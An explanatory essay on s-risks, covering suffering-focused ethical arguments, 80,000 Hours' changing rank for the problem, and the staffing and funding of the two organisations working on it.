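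Someone with an N-ratio of 100:1 and an E-ratio of 1,000:1 expects 1,000 units of happiness for each unit of suffering and counts that suffering as 100, so they value the future at +900. With an N-ratio of 10,000:1 and the same forecast, they would value it at −9,000. The further the E-ratio exceeds the N-ratio, the stronger the case for preventing extinction. When the N-ratio is larger, reducing s-risks or otherwise improving the quality of the future looks better. Even then, it wouldn't be right to cause extinction. DiGiovanni, who doubts that preventing extinction is clearly good, argues firmly against trying to make extinction more likely, partly because altruists should cooperate with people who hold other values.

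Althaus suggests estimating N-ratios with thought experiments. In one, people name the smallest X for which they would create a world where X humans live in a utopia and 100 others suffer extremely. A higher answer suggests a higher N-ratio, but there are no objective units of happiness and suffering, and answers will vary with the wording. They may also vary with the kind of suffering. Althaus imagines Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only for many years of flourishing but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour, so no single ratio describes her values.

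People with high N-ratios hold some form of suffering-focused ethics. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes several versions. On the milder ones, happiness can make up for suffering, but only in large amounts. On "lexical" views, no amount of happiness can justify an increase in the worst suffering, so even a very high E-ratio makes no difference. Another view, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. Someone who accepts it wouldn't count the happy people who would never be born as part of the loss from extinction. V would then shrink, and an s-risk could easily be 100 times as bad.

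One argument for such views starts from an implication of total utilitarianism, which adds up all happiness and subtracts all suffering. On this theory, a world with a huge population in agony can be better than any world of wonderful lives, as long as it also contains a still larger, sufficiently big population whose lives are barely worth living. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called this the very repugnant conclusion. Giving suffering more weight doesn't avoid it, because adding more of the barely good lives would still outweigh the suffering. The argument therefore favours lexical views over those that only give suffering more weight.

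Aaron, another contributor to *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, appeals to self-interest. He would not accept a week of the worst conceivable torture in exchange for any amount of happiness, suspects many others wouldn't either, and knows of no compelling argument that they would be mistaken. The usual objection is that nobody can picture a billion years of happiness, so a refusal may reflect the limits of imagination. People also routinely accept smaller pains for pleasure, though this doesn't show they should accept extreme ones.

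Someone can prioritise s-risks without accepting any of these views. Moral theories disagree about what makes a future good but mostly agree that severe suffering is bad, so reducing it may be a safe choice for someone unsure which theory is right. But uncertainty can also be a reason to prevent extinction, because survivors could go on to work out what matters and then act on it. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that if people settle space before they have done this thinking, civilisations could end up too far apart to coordinate against s-risks.

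In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) writes that people can justify a focus on suffering on either moral or empirical grounds. He considers both important, but guesses that moral disagreement explains more of why some people prioritise s-risks and others prioritise preventing extinction. In his experience, many people who prioritise s-risks accept some of the arguments for optimism about the future. He thinks someone with his own factual beliefs and the values of William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading advocate of longtermism, would probably not make s-risks a top priority, but would still be somewhat concerned about them.

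A resignation at the Center on Long-Term Risk is consistent with this. Mia Taylor decided to leave at the end of August 2025, after six months as interim research director, because she expected to do more good working on other longtermist problems. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) says she expected this mainly because she doesn't share the centre's suffering-focused ethics. She had led the centre's research, so she was almost certainly familiar with the arguments about how likely s-risks are.

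## The problem's rank and its reception in effective altruism

80,000 Hours has to give s-risks a single rank, although its readers disagree as much as Taylor and her former colleagues do. Since 2020 it has ranked s-risks below the problems it recommends to most readers and above nearly everything else people work on, but it has changed both the label for that position and the reasons for it.

### The rank from 2020 to 2026

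The 2020 forum post listed s-risks under "Potential highest priorities" with 16 other issues, including war between great powers, the governance of outer space and atomic-scale manufacturing. 80,000 Hours thought some of the issues it listed were probably as pressing as its top problems, but was very uncertain about each one. The staff described s-risk research as a branch of global priorities research, the study of which problems matter most.

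Many of the organisation's advisers guessed that effective altruists should ideally spend 5–20% of their resources on issues the movement had not historically worked on. An equal split among the 17 issues, which nobody proposed, would have given s-risks about 0.3% to 1.2% of the total. So even people who wanted more exploration weren't necessarily asking for a large s-risk field.

Hilton's 2022 profile labelled s-risks "Sometimes recommended", which was advice to readers about where to work. The label was not necessarily a demotion from the 2020 heading, which marked an issue the staff had yet to investigate properly.

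In October 2024, 80,000 Hours created a category called "emerging challenges" for problems that its staff remained very uncertain about but that might rival the top ones. *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* introduced the category with three examples: the moral status of digital minds, space governance and stable totalitarianism. These were only examples, so s-risks may also have been in the category from the start, but the first clear evidence of their inclusion is from 2025.

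80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to concentrate on helping people manage the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. It revised its list to match on 26 June. It said its "emerging priorities" would now focus more on issues that were speculative but could become critical as AI develops. These included s-risks, digital minds and gradual disempowerment, in which people hand control to AI bit by bit. S-risks therefore stayed on the list largely because of their connection with AI, although Hilton had treated AI as one of several dangerous technologies.

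The same revision moved part of Hilton's case to other entries. The staff replaced their entry on stable totalitarianism with one on AI-enabled power grabs, which they ranked near the top. Digital minds and space governance also have their own entries. A reader most worried about permanent dictatorship can now follow a higher-ranked recommendation, so the rank of "s-risks" understates how much weight the staff give to preventing terrible futures.

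In November 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' website listed s-risks as one of six emerging priorities, below seven "core problems" that range from loss of control over AI to climate change. This rank isn't prominent on the site. In March 2026 the main list page had one-line descriptions of the other five emerging priorities but not of s-risks. The profile still had its older label in October 2025, four months after the revision.

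### What the rank advises

When 80,000 Hours introduced the category of emerging challenges, its staff called work on them "high-variance", meaning that it could achieve a great deal or nothing. Few organisations work on these problems, so newcomers will probably have to set their own direction with little help from collaborators. They might even do harm, because an early mistake can send a small field in the wrong direction. 80,000 Hours suggests that people first learn everything known about the topic, which is often not much, and then help to shape the field and use that experience to judge how pressing the problem is.

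That suits someone self-motivated and creative who is already strongly interested in the subject. The 2020 post described much the same person and added that they might eventually need to create their own job. It's poor advice for someone who needs a steady salary or close supervision.

To encourage readers, the staff mainly point to AI safety, which they think was in a similar position around 2014. Its pioneers had an unusually large influence, partly because nobody else was doing the work. But AI safety is a success chosen in hindsight. Atomic-scale manufacturing was also a potential highest priority in 2020, and it isn't among the 13 problems in the 2026 menu. Someone entering an emerging field can't know which example it will resemble.

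### How many people work on s-risks

Hilton's figure of fewer than 50 people covers those working "explicitly" on reducing s-risks. Readers can roughly check it against the staff lists of the two organisations he named.

In November 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page listed nine staff, six of them researchers, as well as eight summer fellows and four research affiliates, who work independently under a scheme that began in June. The Center for Reducing Suffering's page listed seven team members and two advisers in July 2026. At least one of the seven worked part-time, another was a consultant and a third was studying for a doctorate.

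That makes 20 people, or 28 with the summer fellows. The two groups overlap, since Baumann works at the Center for Reducing Suffering and is a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Tomasik advises both. Hilton's limit allows for about 20 independent researchers and academics beyond these, so it still looks plausible four years later.

A looser definition would give a much larger number. In the first half of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk supervised 15 people through an outside mentoring programme, on three projects about how AI models generalise from their training. Some of them may have had no particular interest in s-risks. The OpenAI team that found the "toxic persona" also did relevant work, without presenting it as s-risk research. The centre itself is also becoming less explicit about s-risks. In its 2024 accounts it said it aimed to reduce "s-risks", but on its *About us*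 page it now gives its goal as addressing "worst-case risks" from advanced AI.

The field has stayed small despite attracting many recruits. The Center on Long-Term Risk took 57 summer fellows between 2020 and 2025, more people than Hilton thought were in the whole field. Only five of them are now among its staff and affiliates, and a sixth, Taylor, is a trustee, though others may be doing related work elsewhere. In 2025 the centre received a record number of applications for the fellowship but accepted only four people, to keep standards high and give each fellow enough supervision. This supports Hilton's remark about the shortage of opportunities, since an extra applicant adds little if nobody has time to train them.

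### Who pays for the work

The Center on Long-Term Risk receives nearly all the money that goes to the two organisations. Its income has fallen each year since 2022, according to its entry in the Charity Commission's register for England and Wales (*Center on Long-term Risk*) and its *2025 Budget* (2025).

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £3.38 million | £1.72 million |
| 2023 | £3.04 million | £2.01 million |
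| 2024 | £2.31 million | £2.36 million |
| 2025 (budget) | £1.97 million | £1.50 million |

Most of the planned fall in spending for 2025 came from leaving an expensive office rather than from cutting research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* (2024) put rent and maintenance at £602,000, repairs due at the end of the lease at £115,000 and depreciation at £282,000. Together these made up about 42% of the year's spending. The centre spent £857,000 on staff in 2024 and budgeted £880,000 for 2025. The 2025 budget also leaves out depreciation and a separate fund for grants to outside researchers.

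The centre did shrink, however. It reported 17 employees for 2024, almost twice as many as it listed in November 2026, though the earlier figure may include people who worked for only part of the year. For 2026 it sought $400,000 to help hire up to four researchers and a community coordinator. By November two new researchers and a community manager had joined, and Daniel Tan, who worked on inoculation prompting, had left on a sabbatical that might become permanent. The centre had not posted a 2026 budget on its website by October.

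Grants provided about 90% of the Center on Long-Term Risk's income in 2024. Its *Transparency* page lists four institutional funders: Macroscopic Ventures, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland. Jonas Vollmer, a trustee of the centre in 2024, co-founded both the centre and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, and the centre has advised Macroscopic on its grants. Macroscopic's support is therefore weak evidence that people outside the field find the case for s-risk work persuasive. Coefficient Giving's support is better evidence, since it funds work on many other problems.

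The Center for Reducing Suffering has far less money. Its yearly budget had been around $125,000, and it expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026 after four people joined. When a reader asked how seven people could work on so little, a co-founder replied that many were part-time, making about five full-time posts, and that the co-founder took no regular salary. According to *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025), the organisation had $75,000 in reserve, all its money comes from individual donors, and $100,000 would be enough to keep its key staff. A modest donation could therefore make a visible difference there. The larger centre keeps about a year's spending in reserve and has more trouble finding suitable researchers.

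The two organisations together spend around $3 million a year. By comparison, 80,000 Hours put worldwide spending against factory farming at about $410 million a year in 2024, and still called that problem highly neglected.

### Should s-risks rank higher?

Neglect is the best argument for ranking s-risks higher. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, so a recruit to the s-risk field, which has 50 people, has a twentyfold advantage from neglect. If an s-risk worse than extinction is a hundredth as likely as extinction from AI, and the two problems are otherwise alike, that advantage makes up for only a fifth of the difference in likelihood. The s-risk would then have to be at least five times as bad, or correspondingly easier to prevent, to deserve equal priority. If it were a tenth as likely, it would already deserve higher priority.

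Both fractions are invented, but Hilton's guess about likelihood is too vague to rule out either, so the guess alone can't show that the problem belongs below the top of the list. The twentyfold advantage is also uncertain, because some alignment research reduces s-risks and some may increase them.

The other emerging priorities are neglected too. The staff wrote in 2024 that only dozens of people worked full-time on the moral status of digital minds. Someone choosing between that problem and s-risks would need another reason to prefer s-risks, such as a belief that deliberate cruelty or conflict between AI systems could cause far more suffering than careless treatment of digital minds.

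Two of 80,000 Hours' other positions favour ranking s-risks higher. It says it is relatively open to issues where it is very unsure what to do, or even whether the work has much effect, because it cares about expected value. So uncertainty about interventions shouldn't count heavily against s-risks unless it lowers the expected benefit. The staff also moved factory farming into their top group in 2024, and noted that people who doubt the future will be good have more reason to relieve suffering or improve the quality of the future. That doubt would also strengthen the case for reducing s-risks.

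But factory farming is making billions of animals suffer now, and campaigners can see whether a reform helps them. The 80,000 Hours staff also consider the problem moderately tractable. Nobody can observe an s-risk becoming less likely, which makes a middling rank defensible, particularly in a list meant for people choosing jobs. The rank would be harder to defend as a judgement about research funding, since a donor can pay for exploratory work without giving up a career for it.

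### Citations and responses

The profile has been cited more than debated. An online encyclopedia cites it and Daniel's 2017 talk for the definition of an s-risk. In June 2026, the introductory *S-risk* page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, still gave 80,000 Hours' rating as "potential highest priority area". That rating came from the organisation's 2022 list and predated the later changes. Effective Thesis' *Preventing S-risks* recommends the subject as a research topic and makes a similar argument about technology concentrating power, but calls s-risks speculative.

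Direct responses to Hilton seem scarce. This is only weak evidence of agreement, because critics have little to dispute in a short survey with no probability estimate. People who think s-risks deserve more attention have usually argued with the effective altruism movement as a whole.

In one forum discussion about why so few effective altruists work on s-risks, participants suggested that the subject is distressing, that people wrongly assume only those who care solely about suffering should work on it, and that newcomers without a technical background see no way to contribute. One participant thought the most common reason was that people find the scenarios unlikely, which is also why Hilton puts extinction first. These were participants' impressions, and nobody had surveyed people who chose other problems.

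80,000 Hours has published little on s-risks. By November 2026 its archive held 11 items tagged "S-risks": the profile, the 2024 newsletter and nine podcast episodes. The tag for engineered pandemics had 46 items and the one for digital minds had 18. The s-risks tag is applied loosely and includes a 2018 interview about feeding the world through a nuclear winter. Five of the episodes have appeared since March 2025. They are mostly about AI and who will control it, and none has s-risks in its title.

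Some effective altruists made a separate complaint when 80,000 Hours announced its turn to AI. They objected that a group which attracts people through a general wish to do good shouldn't commit itself so heavily to one cause, and feared it would lose people who care most about other problems. Staff accepted that they might reach fewer people, but replied that careers differ so much in impact that they could still do more good by saying plainly how urgent they think AI is. 80,000 Hours later called the decision "a significant bet" and accepted that AI progress might stall or other problems might prove more pressing. It encouraged readers with different values to draw up their own priorities.

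This complaint applies only partly to s-risks, which 80,000 Hours added to its list by name after it shifted its focus to AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research on AI personas and bargaining fits the new focus well. The Center for Reducing Suffering also worries about extremist ideologies and the spread of wild animals or factory farms into space, some of which could happen without advanced AI. 80,000 Hours no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to AI and warns that its views on them will probably go out of date.
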